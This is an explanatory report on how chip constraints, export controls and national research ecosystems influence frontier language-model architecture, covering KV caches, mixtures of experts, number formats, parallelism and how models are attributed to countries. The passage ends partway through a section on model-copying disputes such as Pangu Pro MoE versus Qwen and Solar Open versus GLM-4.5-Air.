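# How national research ecosystems and hardware access shape frontier AI model design

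## How language models and the chips that run them work

A large language model is a program that continues text by calculating, from the words so far, which words are likely to come next. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, come from a few companies in a few countries, and building one takes thousands of specialised chips. The French company Mistral trained its Large 4 model for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Countries differ in which chips their developers can buy, and in their universities, researchers and public funding. These differences may or may not affect a model's design, such as how many layers it has, how it stores earlier text and how many bits it uses for each number. To judge whether they do, a reader needs some idea of what these features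 are for and how much of a chip's computing time and memory they use.

### From one token to the next

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. *How does LLM inference work*, a handbook from the software company Modular, describes the two parts of each transformer layer. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and starts on the next one.

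An attention layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the newest token's query by the key of every token so far. This gives one number per token, which is large when the query and key point the same way. The layer then rescales these numbers so that they add up to one, and uses them as weights in an average of the values. This lets the vector for "it" pick up information from "bridge" in "the bridge closed after engineers found cracks in it". A layer typically has dozens of units, called heads, that do this in parallel with different queries, keys and values.

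The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so there is no reason to compute them twice. The software saves them in the KV cache (K for key, V for value). Without the cache, the model would have to work through the entire text again for every token it adds. With it, the model computes only the new token's vectors, but the chip has to fetch the whole cache from memory at each step, and the cache gets longer with every token. The online textbook *How to Scale Your Model*, by Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), gives the size in its chapter *All About Transformer Inference*:

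KV cache = 2 × bytes per number × numbers per head × key-value heads × layers × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for the key and the value that the cache stores for each token. Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, has 40 layers, each with 40 heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB. The model takes 26 GB, so the caches for four users with texts of that length take more memory than the model.

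Later models have smaller caches for their size, mostly because several heads now share one set of keys and values, but cache sizes still vary widely. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a cache of 516 KB per token for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 70 KB for the company's own DeepSeek-V3, which compresses the cache with a method called multi-head latent attention. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is about 52 GB for Llama and 7 GB for DeepSeek-V3.

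Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, notes how close in structure DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 still are to GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019. National differences in model design are therefore mostly in the details of one family of networks, the transformer. Transformers have lasted partly because they suit the chips. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, credits their success in part to how efficiently pretraining uses parallel hardware.

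### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. In a typical layer, about three quarters of them belong to the feed-forward part, according to the textbook's chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model instead has many feed-forward networks in a layer, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4 is an MoE model with 1 trillion parameters in total, of which it uses 49 billion, called the active parameters, for any single token.

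The usual estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Mistral Large 4 therefore needs about 0.3 trillion operations per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 6 trillion. Mistral Large 4 uses 5% of its parameters for each token, which is not extreme. The sparsest open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in the table in Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* use about 3%.

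A mixture-of-experts (MoE) design reduces only the arithmetic. All the experts must stay in memory, since the next token may need any of them, and vectors have to travel to whichever chip holds the right expert. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson of Google (2026) therefore describe MoE as helping training but making the finished model harder to run.

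### Training, inference and number formats

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more probable. This takes six operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four to calculate the adjustment. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions or writes software. Developers use example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Inference, the use of the finished model, takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token.

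Training needs far more memory than inference. Austin and colleagues estimate that training a dense model with 13 billion parameters takes 40 GB for the parameters, 100 GB for the running statistics used to adjust them, and around 2.5 TB for intermediate results. Inference needs only 26 GB for the parameters, plus memory for the KV cache.

Training and inference overlap more than they used to. Reinforcement learning, which comes late in training, consists largely of generating text, so a chip that is slow at inference slows this stage too. Zhao and colleagues name generation speed as a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, DeepSeek built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of simulated work environments at once for the model to practise in, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

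A number format fixes how many bits each number takes up. BF16, long the default, uses 16 bits, or two bytes. FP8 uses one byte and FP4 half a byte. In each format, one bit stores the sign, and the rest are split between an exponent, which sets how large or small a number can be, and a fraction, which sets its precision. Switching from BF16 to FP8 halves the memory needed for parameters and the data chips have to move, and it speeds up arithmetic on chips with FP8 circuits. It also increases rounding error, which usually affects training more than inference. Developers can mix formats. The post-trained versions of DeepSeek-V4, for example, store their experts in FP4 and everything else in FP8.

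### What limits an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip built for this kind of arithmetic. The textbook's chapter *How to Think About TPUs* describes Google's TPU as a core for multiplying matrices with a stack of fast memory attached, a description that also roughly fits Nvidia's GPUs. Four quantities matter most: how many operations the chip performs per second, how much data its memory holds, how fast it can read that memory (the memory bandwidth), and how fast it exchanges data with other chips (the interconnect).

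The table compares two Nvidia chips, the H100 from 2022 and the Rubin, which is now in full production, using figures from Nvidia's H100 and Vera Rubin pages. It lists the H100 at half its advertised arithmetic speed because that speed applies only to matrices with a particular pattern of zeros.

| | H100 | Rubin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in BF16, trillion operations per second | 989 | 4,000 | 4.0× |
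| Arithmetic in FP8, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8× |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6× |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 5.7× |
| Interconnect to nearby GPUs | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 3.3× |

Chips' arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth improve at different rates. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Between the H100 and the Rubin, bandwidth grew faster than BF16 arithmetic speed but slower than FP8 arithmetic speed, so which one a developer runs short of depends on the number format as well as the chip.

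Interconnect is the hardest of the four to put in one number. A Rubin's links to GPUs elsewhere in the data centre run at 0.45 TB/s, much slower than its links to neighbours. Generating text also involves many small messages, for which the delay before data arrives can matter more than the data rate. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits of inference speed, describes hardware by nearly the same four quantities but uses delay between chips as the fourth. Nvidia cut back the interconnect in the H800, a version of the H100 made to comply with US export rules.

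An invented example shows how each quantity can become the limit. A chip performs 100 trillion operations per second, holds 100 GB and reads its memory at 1 TB per second. It runs a dense model whose 40 billion parameters take one byte each, or 40 GB in total, and whose KV cache takes 100 KB per token.

When a user submits a 10,000-token prompt, the chip can process all the tokens together. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 800 trillion operations, or 8 seconds. Reading the parameters takes only 0.04 seconds, because the chip reads them once for all the tokens. Arithmetic speed is therefore the limit, and faster memory would barely reduce the total time.

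Then the model writes its answer. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to generate them one at a time, and for each it reads all 40 GB of parameters plus 1 GB of cache. Reading this data takes 41 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.8. Memory bandwidth now limits the speed to about 24 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle 98% of the time.

The standard remedy is to serve many users at once, since they can share each reading of the parameters. At 50 users, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. But each user also needs a 1 GB cache, and the chip has only 60 GB to spare. If each user's text grows to 100,000 tokens, six users fill that memory. Memory capacity then limits the number of users, and the chip stays far below its full arithmetic speed.

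Suppose the owner adds a second chip to get through prompts faster. Each chip takes half of every matrix, which cuts the arithmetic for the 10,000 tokens to 4 seconds. But each chip then has only partial results, which the two have to swap twice in every layer. If the model has 50 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers at two bytes each, each chip sends 16 GB. This takes only 0.16 seconds over a link of 100 GB per second, but 16 seconds over a link of 1 GB per second, which makes the two chips slower than one.

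Memory now gets the most attention of the four. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the capacity, bandwidth and energy cost of memory affect performance more than arithmetic does. This applies most to generating text. Pretraining and reading prompts reuse each parameter for many tokens, so arithmetic speed often still limits them.

### Dividing the work among chips

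No single GPU in the table can hold a model with a trillion parameters, so developers divide it among several chips. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix among chips, which combine their partial results in every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. Only the vectors at the boundary between runs have to move, but chips lose some time waiting for work from the previous chip. Expert parallelism places the experts of an MoE model on different chips and sends each token's vector to the chips that hold its experts and back. Large training runs generally also use data parallelism, in which several copies of the model process different text.

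Zhao and colleagues calculated how much the links between chips limit the speed of DeepSeek-V3 when each chip holds one expert. Every token makes two trips across the network in each of 61 layers. Network links of 50 GB per second would alone cap output at about 67 tokens per second for each user. With Nvidia's 900 GB per second links, the cap would be around 1,200. Both figures are theoretical ceilings, which real systems do not reach.

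### The design choices that hardware can affect

Austin and colleagues remark that promising architectures routinely fail because they cannot run efficiently at scale, or because nobody does the work to make them. A developer who knows the chips in advance can choose a design to suit them, and the four quantities bear on these choices in particular:

- Width and depth, that is, the length of each token's vector and the number of layers. Parameters grow in step with depth but with the square of width. In a two-chip example in the textbook's chapter *All About Rooflines*, the chips can split a multiplication without waiting on the link only if the width exceeds about 8,800, and a slower link would raise that threshold. Extra depth costs time, because a token has to pass through the layers in order.
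- The number of experts, and how many of them each token uses. Adding experts while each token still uses the same few takes more memory, and usually more chips to hold them, for nearly the same arithmetic.
- The attention method, which largely determines the size of the cache. On eight TPUs of an older type, Austin and colleagues calculate, Llama 2 13B runs out of memory at about 16 users with 8,192 tokens each, and can produce at most some 790 tokens per second. With a cache one fifth the size, 64 users fit and the ceiling rises to about 3,760.
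- The number format, which changes the demand on memory capacity, bandwidth and interconnect all at once.
- The parallel layout, meaning how the developer combines the ways of dividing the model. MaxText's *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, a guide to software for training on Google's chips, says that good performance often requires choosing the layout and the model's dimensions together, and it supplies separate examples for three generations of TPU.

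## When a chip or a country can be said to shape a design

Competent developers take their chips into account, so a model's fit with its hardware proves little about what caused the design. Suppose a company can buy only chips with slow links between servers, and its engineers design a model that sends each token only to experts on a few servers. This design suits the hardware, but the engineers might have chosen it even with fast links, because less traffic saves money on any network. The slow links shaped the design only if the same company, with the same money, staff and customers, would have chosen a different design if it could have bought other chips.

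A shortage can also make a model smaller without changing its structure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained many small models to find the best way to divide a computing budget between parameters and training tokens. For Meta's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the resulting formula suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built a model with 405 billion parameters. For a tenth of that budget, it gives about 136 billion parameters and 4.9 trillion tokens. Meta could have trained that smaller model with the same kind of layers, attention method and number format. Size is also a design choice, but a country whose companies build smaller versions of everyone else's models is in a different position from one whose companies build models with a different structure.

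For a country to have shaped a design, its laws, suppliers or public money must also have determined which chips the builder could get. Likewise, universities and researchers shaped a design if the builder would have chosen differently without them.

### Four tests

Nobody can train the same company's model again under a different trade policy, so the evidence is indirect.

The most direct evidence is the builders' own explanation, ideally in a technical report that names both the chip and the feature it led to. But a company may leave out its commercial reasons, or its engineers may find that a feature works and only later understand why it suits the chip. The leading US companies publish little about their architectures, so there is often no such explanation for their best models.

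The feature should also relieve the shortage the developer actually faced. *GQLA* (2026), a paper on fitting attention to different chips, compares how many operations two Nvidia chips can perform per byte read from memory. The figure is about 295 for the H800 and 31 for the export-restricted H20-3e, which has faster memory but only about a seventh of the arithmetic speed. Standard attention needs roughly one operation per byte when generating text, so memory bandwidth limits its speed on both chips. A method that performs 295 operations per byte would keep an H800 fully busy, but on an H20-3e the arithmetic would take over nine times as long as the reading. A shortage of memory bandwidth would therefore be a poor explanation for why a company with only H20-3e chips adopted such a method. This test is less useful for features that relieve almost any shortage, such as a shorter number format,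 which saves memory, bandwidth and network traffic on any chip.

Another test is whether builders without the shortage choose differently. If companies that can buy any chip adopt the same feature for their own reasons, the shortage was not necessary for it. These comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the shortage, because companies also differ in their customers and habits, and they read each other's papers. A shortage might push one company into a design early, and its rivals might then copy it because it is cheap to run. A later comparison would show no difference between them, wrongly suggesting that the shortage had played no part.

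Lastly, the choice should change when the shortage ends or the builder moves to a different chip. *GLM-5* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on their model, gives a small example. Like DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 uses multi-head latent attention. Its developers write that DeepSeek chose the number of attention heads to suit the H800, and that this number is "inappropriate for other hardware". They cut the number of heads by a third and made each one wider. This reduced the computation needed to generate text without adding to the computation needed for training, and scores on four benchmarks stayed about the same. This is a rival's account of DeepSeek's reasons, but it suggests that the chip influenced the number of heads much more than the attention method, which GLM-5 kept.

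This test can miss an effect when a company keeps a design after the reason for it has gone, because its software and its engineers' skills are built around that design. The test can also find an effect where there is none, because companies replace their models every few months and change many things for reasons unrelated to chips.

A builder's stated reason and a matching shortage can show that a design fits its hardware. We need a comparison, either with other builders or with the same builder at another time, to show that the builder would otherwise have chosen a different design.

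### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay from Google Research, is the best-known argument that hardware steers AI research. Its title refers to cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers invented backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each parameter, in the 1960s and reinvented it twice by 1988. Yet the field took about three more decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction. Hooker attributes much of the delay to the general-purpose processors of the time, which passed all data through a single channel to memory and were bad at multiplying matrices. GPUs, built for graphics and video games, happened to be good at this. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to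 train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker also gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on other chips, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to model. The history of neural networks is better evidence, because researchers changed their minds about them after the hardware changed.

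Later writers mostly agree that hardware steers research but disagree about how far anyone can correct for it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence chips, because writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available helps create a market for it. Hooker had already predicted that chipmakers would come to support some neglected techniques, such as low-precision number formats, and they have. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes 4-bit formats, mixtures of experts and new attention methods as developing alongside chips that support them.

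Chips designed around today's models may make it harder to switch to different ones. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of adding one token at a time. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) recommends chips with lower-level, reconfigurable building blocks, partly because attention is not the only method that matters.

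These are mostly arguments and forecasts, but *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) measures how much small models for cars and robots gain from being fitted to their chip. A search for the best architecture for a particular chip produced a model that ran as fast as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose model, and had 19% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. That is a large gain, though it may not carry over to frontier models, which run on thousands of chips.

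The hardware lottery is a claim about a whole field. Developers in most countries have used Nvidia GPUs or chips with similar strengths, so if GPUs helped the transformer succeed, they did so everywhere, and comparing countries would not reveal it. Hardware can explain differences between countries' designs only where the countries use different hardware.

### Builders under no export controls

Companies have reasons other than export controls to fit a model to its hardware. Google, a US company, was doing it years before the first US controls on AI chips, in 2022.

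*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) describes mixture-of-experts language models built on clusters of 16 to 32 Nvidia K40 GPUs. GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching (choosing between different instructions), so it made sense to switch whole experts on and off instead of individual units. The network connecting the GPUs could also be thousands of times slower than their arithmetic. To avoid waiting for it, an expert had to perform thousands of operations for every number it received or sent. An expert with *n* inputs, one hidden layer of *h* units and *n* outputs performs 2*nh* multiplications and moves 2*n* numbers, so the ratio is *h*. The experts in these models had hidden layers thousands of units wide.

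Google then moved the idea to its own chips. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, trained a translation model with 600 billion parameters on 2,048 TPU v3 cores in four days. They rewrote the routing of tokens to experts as linear algebra, the kind of calculation for which Google had built the TPU and its software. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, are more explicit. They designed their model "with TPUs in mind", and TPUs need to know the size of every array in advance. A router decides only while the model is running how many tokens each expert will get. Their solution was to give every expert a fixed number of places:

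places per expert = (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

With 6,400 tokens, 64 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has places for 125 tokens. If the router sends 140 tokens to the same expert, 15 of them skip the layer. A higher capacity factor drops fewer tokens but wastes memory and arithmetic on empty places. The model usually dropped less than 1% of tokens.

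The case that the TPU shaped this feature is fairly good. The builders give the chip as a reason, and fixed places meet its requirement exactly. The 2017 models, which Shazeer also worked on, provide a rough comparison. They ran on GPUs and relied on softer penalties during training to spread tokens among experts, but much else had changed by the time of the later design. Lepikhin and colleagues also say they limit the tokens per expert to balance the load, which matters on GPUs too.

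Google had already used mixtures of experts on GPUs, so the TPU did not lead it to adopt them. Fedus and colleagues write that GPU clusters could also train their kind of model.

Meta, by contrast, chose a dense model over a mixture of experts for Llama 3 "to maximize training stability", part of a general policy of keeping things simple. It trained the largest version on up to 16,000 H100s. The reason for choosing a dense model has nothing to do with a shortage or surplus of chips, although a company with fewer chips might have found it harder to keep the design simple.

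The hardware affected a detail of Llama 3's design. Meta divided the model into 16 pipeline stages, each on different GPUs. Eight layers per stage would have made 128, but the first stage had extra data to store and the last had extra calculations to do, so Meta removed one layer from each, leaving 126.

In April 2025, Meta switched from dense models to mixtures of experts, even though it could still buy Nvidia's best chips and no export rule forced the change. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced the company's first mixture-of-experts models, which Meta said gave higher quality for a fixed amount of training computation and cost less to run. The switch ended a contrast from mid-2024, when Llama 3 was dense and mixtures of experts were coming out of China, which could have suggested that companies with plenty of chips build dense models. Meta may have learned from DeepSeek-V3, which came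 out before Llama 4.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. Its 117 billion parameters would take 234 GB in BF16 and need at least three such GPUs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company stored the experts, which hold 98% of the parameters, in MXFP4, a format that averages 4.25 bits per parameter. This reduces the model to about 65 GB and leaves some room for the KV cache. OpenAI presents the number format as the means of fitting the model on one GPU. It does not say that it chose the number of parameters for the same purpose, although that seems likely.

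The limit was the hardware available to users, not to OpenAI, which spent 2.1 million H100-hours training this model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says the aim is to let everyone from individual developers to governments run the models on their own infrastructure, and mentions emerging markets and organisations with small budgets. Meta had a similar target for the smallest Llama 4 model, which fits on one H100 in a 4-bit format.

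### National and company causes

Google, Meta and OpenAI, all American companies, fitted models to hardware, so the practice is not in itself a sign of scarcity or of any national style. A country can, however, affect which chips its companies can buy, in what numbers and at what price.

Even a strong effect of hardware on design may be unrelated to the country where a model is developed. Google designed the TPU for its own use, while Meta and OpenAI, which are subject to the same laws, trained Llama 3 and gpt-oss on Nvidia GPUs. If a feature of Google's models comes from the TPU, it results from one company's decision.

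A company's business model also shapes its designs. A company that runs its model on its own servers and sells access can spread the model's experts over hundreds of chips, while one that publishes its parameters for others to run has to think about users with a single GPU. Chinese developers who publish their models have the same incentive to make them small or cheap to run as OpenAI had with gpt-oss, and they would have it even without export controls.

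Comparisons within a country help to separate these causes. If a shortage of one chip shaped designs, the effect should appear in most of the companies that faced the shortage, and less often in similar companies abroad. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 are both Chinese but have different numbers of attention heads, so being Chinese did not determine that number. The country may still have had an indirect effect. DeepSeek used the H800, a chip that was made because of US export rules, and GLM-5's developers adapted their model to seven families of Chinese-made chips. If so, national circumstances limited the choice of chips, and each company fitted its design to the ones it picked.

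A hardware shortage in one country can also affect designs in another. If OpenAI chose the size of gpt-oss partly for users in places where GPUs are scarce, then hardware conditions abroad influenced an American model.

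## Which country and which laboratory made a model

Any comparison of countries first has to assign each model to a country. This can be done by where the developer has its headquarters, where the authors work, where the model was trained, or who owns the developer. These rules give the same answer for most models, but different answers for models from companies with laboratories in several countries, including some of the companies that build the most capable models. The best rule depends on the question. Headquarters and place of training matter most for access to chips, while the authors' workplaces show more about the role of universities and researchers.

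### How the main counts work

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of more than 3,500 models. It assigns each large-scale model to the country where the model's developers are headquartered, or to a "Multinational" category if they are headquartered in different countries. By this count, the United States accounts for over half of the known large-scale models and China for a quarter, and China's share has been growing. The European Union has 45 models and the United Kingdom 42.

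"Large-scale" here means that training took more than 10²³ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 380 times as many, so the count includes many models that were never near the frontier. Epoch calls a model "frontier" only if it was among the top ten by training computation when it came out.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, uses Epoch's data but counts a smaller group, called notable models. Epoch picks these by hand, for reasons such as a record on a recognised test, over 1,000 citations or wide use. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it belongs to an institution based there, so it can count for several countries. For 2025 the report gives 50 models for the United States, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United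 Kingdom. The report's web page, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, perhaps because Epoch keeps adding models to its database. The ratio between the two countries is almost the same.

If a US company and a Chinese company build a model together, Epoch's count of large-scale models classes it as multinational and adds it to neither country's total. Stanford's count adds it to both. A separate Epoch study of computing trends in China counts it as Chinese, because the study treats a model as developed in China if at least one of its developers has its headquarters there. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses Epoch's large-scale models but sorts them by the authors' institutions, so two charts of the same data can differ.

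Counts by country also depend on which models are included. For its study of China, Epoch dropped the requirement that a model be notable because Chinese models had been less likely to qualify, and it warns that its coverage of them may still be worse. Stanford's count of 50 to 30 may therefore understate how many models are built in China.

Google DeepMind is the hardest laboratory to assign to a country, because it was founded in London but has been owned by Google since 2014. Stanford's tally by organisation includes DeepMind's work under Google, which had 12 notable models in 2025. The United Kingdom's total that year was one, so the country count probably does not treat every Google model with authors in London as British. Calling these models American is probably right for a question about chips, because DeepMind trains on Google's TPUs, but it understates a large British contribution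 if the question is about researchers. Epoch acknowledges that its own rule of assigning models by headquarters may underestimate countries where international companies employ people but few domestic companies build large models.

The first Llama model, from 2023, raises the same problem for France. Meta is American but has a research laboratory in Paris. Three of the first six people listed on the Llama paper (Thibaut Lavril, Marie-Anne Lachaux and Timothée Lacroix) also co-wrote the paper on Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral released later that year. Llama is American by headquarters but could also be French by Stanford's rule, depending on whether an author's "institution" means the laboratory or the company that owns it.

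Companies can also move. In 2025 the Chinese start-up Manus was closing its operations in China and cutting 80% of its staff there, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese-language news. A database that recorded only Manus's current headquarters would list the work it had done in China under another country.

Counts of models by type of organisation show that companies now build nearly all leading models, but they are also a poor measure of where the ideas came from. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, Stanford HAI attributes 87 to industry, five to collaborations between industry and universities, two to other organisations and only one to a university alone. Yet Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four notable models that year, and the University of Illinois to three. Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* defines a collaboration as a model with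 at least 30% of its authors from industry and at least 30% from universities. A paper with 75 company authors and 25 university authors would not count as a collaboration, even if the university group had invented the attention method.

### Four kinds of borrowing

All these counts list each model under whoever released it, though part of it may come from elsewhere. A developer can adopt an architecture that someone else published, start from someone else's trained parameters (weights), reuse a single component, or train on another model's answers. Who should get credit depends on which of these the developer did, and each leaves different traces.

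Adopting a published architecture is normal. GLM-5, for example, uses DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. Such borrowing is easy to detect in an open-weight model, because the files released with the parameters list the number of layers, heads and experts. But a similar structure does not mean the parameters are related. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, closely follows the structure of DeepSeek-V3, but Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, found no statistically significant match between the two models' parameters.

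Starting from someone else's parameters saves much more work, since the new model inherits the results of expensive pretraining. The developer may continue the training or change the structure first. In upcycling, for example, the developer turns a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying its feed-forward networks to make the experts, then trains it further. Many developers reuse others' parameters openly. The South Korean company Upstage made an earlier model, SOLAR-10.7B, by stacking the first 24 and last 24 layers of the 32-layer Mistral 7B. Zhang and Goldstein's test recovered this arrangement from the parameters alone.

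Their test relies on an arbitrary feature of neural networks. The *n* numbers in each token's vector could be in any other order and the model would work equally well, provided every layer used the same order. Training starts from random parameters and mostly leaves the initial order in place, because reordering would not improve the predictions. Two models with a common ancestor therefore tend to keep matching orders, while separately started models have unrelated ones. The test takes the tokens that both models know, finds the rotation that best maps one model's vectors onto the other's, and then measures how close this rotation is to a simple reordering. The score, *c*, is *n* for a perfect match. The probability *p* of getting such a score by chance is roughly at most

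p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor *n*! accounts for the number of possible reorderings. Zhang and Goldstein discarded the token vectors of Qwen2.5-0.5B, where *n* is 896, and trained new ones from scratch with a different tokenizer. For this model, the formula drops below 1 only when the score *c* exceeds about 102. The score was 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens of training, too low to show anything, and 326 after 12 billion, which gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

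They also trained four small models, using two random starting points and two sets of data. Models matched only if they shared a starting point, even when they were trained on the same text. The test therefore detects inherited parameters rather than shared data. It cannot yet determine how related models descend from one another, such as which of two relatives a third model is closer to, and some deliberate disguises might defeat it.

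A reused component may be a tokenizer, an image encoder (the part of a model that converts images into vectors), or the code that runs the model. Comparing two models part by part can reveal shared parameters in a component, and copyright notices often reveal shared code. Neither finding shows that the rest of the model is a copy.

Training on another model's answers, called distillation, is the hardest to prove because it copies no parameters. One way to detect it is to watermark the original model's answers. *TextSeal* (2026) does this by making the model slightly favour certain words in a pattern that readers do not notice. A model trained on the watermarked text can inherit this bias, which the owner can then test for. In one experiment, *TextSeal* used a 14-billion-parameter model's written reasoning on 5,000 mathematics problems to train a 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's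 score on a set of school mathematics problems rose by 10 to 15%, about as much with watermarked text as without. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) also aims to let owners detect distillation, but both methods work only on text that the owner marked beforehand.

Without such a mark, similar answers are weak evidence of a shared origin. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models by the words they are most likely to produce in response to 250 fixed questions. The similarities follow known family relationships, but the paper says outputs cannot reliably establish a model's exact origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) notes that methods without access to a model's parameters offer fewer statistical guarantees.

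A model's answers are more convincing evidence of its origin when they contain something nobody else would know. In 2024 the developers of MiniCPM, a Chinese model, complained that Llama3-V, a US student project, had copied their work. They supported the complaint with questions about rare ancient inscriptions on bone, to which Llama3-V gave the answers that MiniCPM had learned, so borrowing between the two countries goes in both directions.

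### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters designed for its own Ascend chips. Four days later an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had upcycled it from Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler measure than Zhang and Goldstein's. For each layer, it calculates how widely the numbers spread around their average in each of the four matrices that produce attention's queries, keys, values and output. This gives four curves per model, with one point per layer. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, or 0.927 on average. Most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The two models' feed-forward networks also had similar curves. A model that Alibaba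 is known to have upcycled still resembled its parent on this measure.

Huawei's code also contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. A former Huawei employee claimed that the model reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's digest.

Huawei denied the allegation on 5 July. Its Noah's Ark Lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had followed the relevant standards when using open-source code. Using such code could explain the copyright notice, because developers often adapt published code to run a model with entirely new parameters. HonestAGI's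 analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it, according to The Decoder.

The correlations are striking, but they reduce matrices with millions of numbers to a single number per layer. Yoon and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which includes models of different sizes that Alibaba presumably trained separately. Similar training recipes may therefore produce similar curves without copying. Zhang and Goldstein report that the measure was right 99.6% of the time on a benchmark of model relationships, but they still list Pangu Pro MoE under models of "unclear origin". The resemblance needs an explanation, but HonestAGI has not proved that it resulted from copying.

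Both companies are Chinese, so the dispute doesn't affect a count by country. It matters more for judging how chips affect design. Reuters reports Huawei's claim that this was the first large model built entirely on Ascend. If its parameters came from Qwen, some of the pretraining took place elsewhere, and the model would be poor evidence that Ascend chips can handle that work alone. Alibaba might also have chosen the dimensions of its attention layers. Huawei could still have arranged the experts to suit its own chips, because a dense parent model has no experts to copy.

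### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

The South Korean dispute did involve two countries. Upstage had entered its model Solar Open 100B in a government programme that required developers to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of another Korean company, Sionic AI, alleged that the model was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Venture Square's *Upstage AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* describes Ko's main evidence as a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' layer normalisation parameters.

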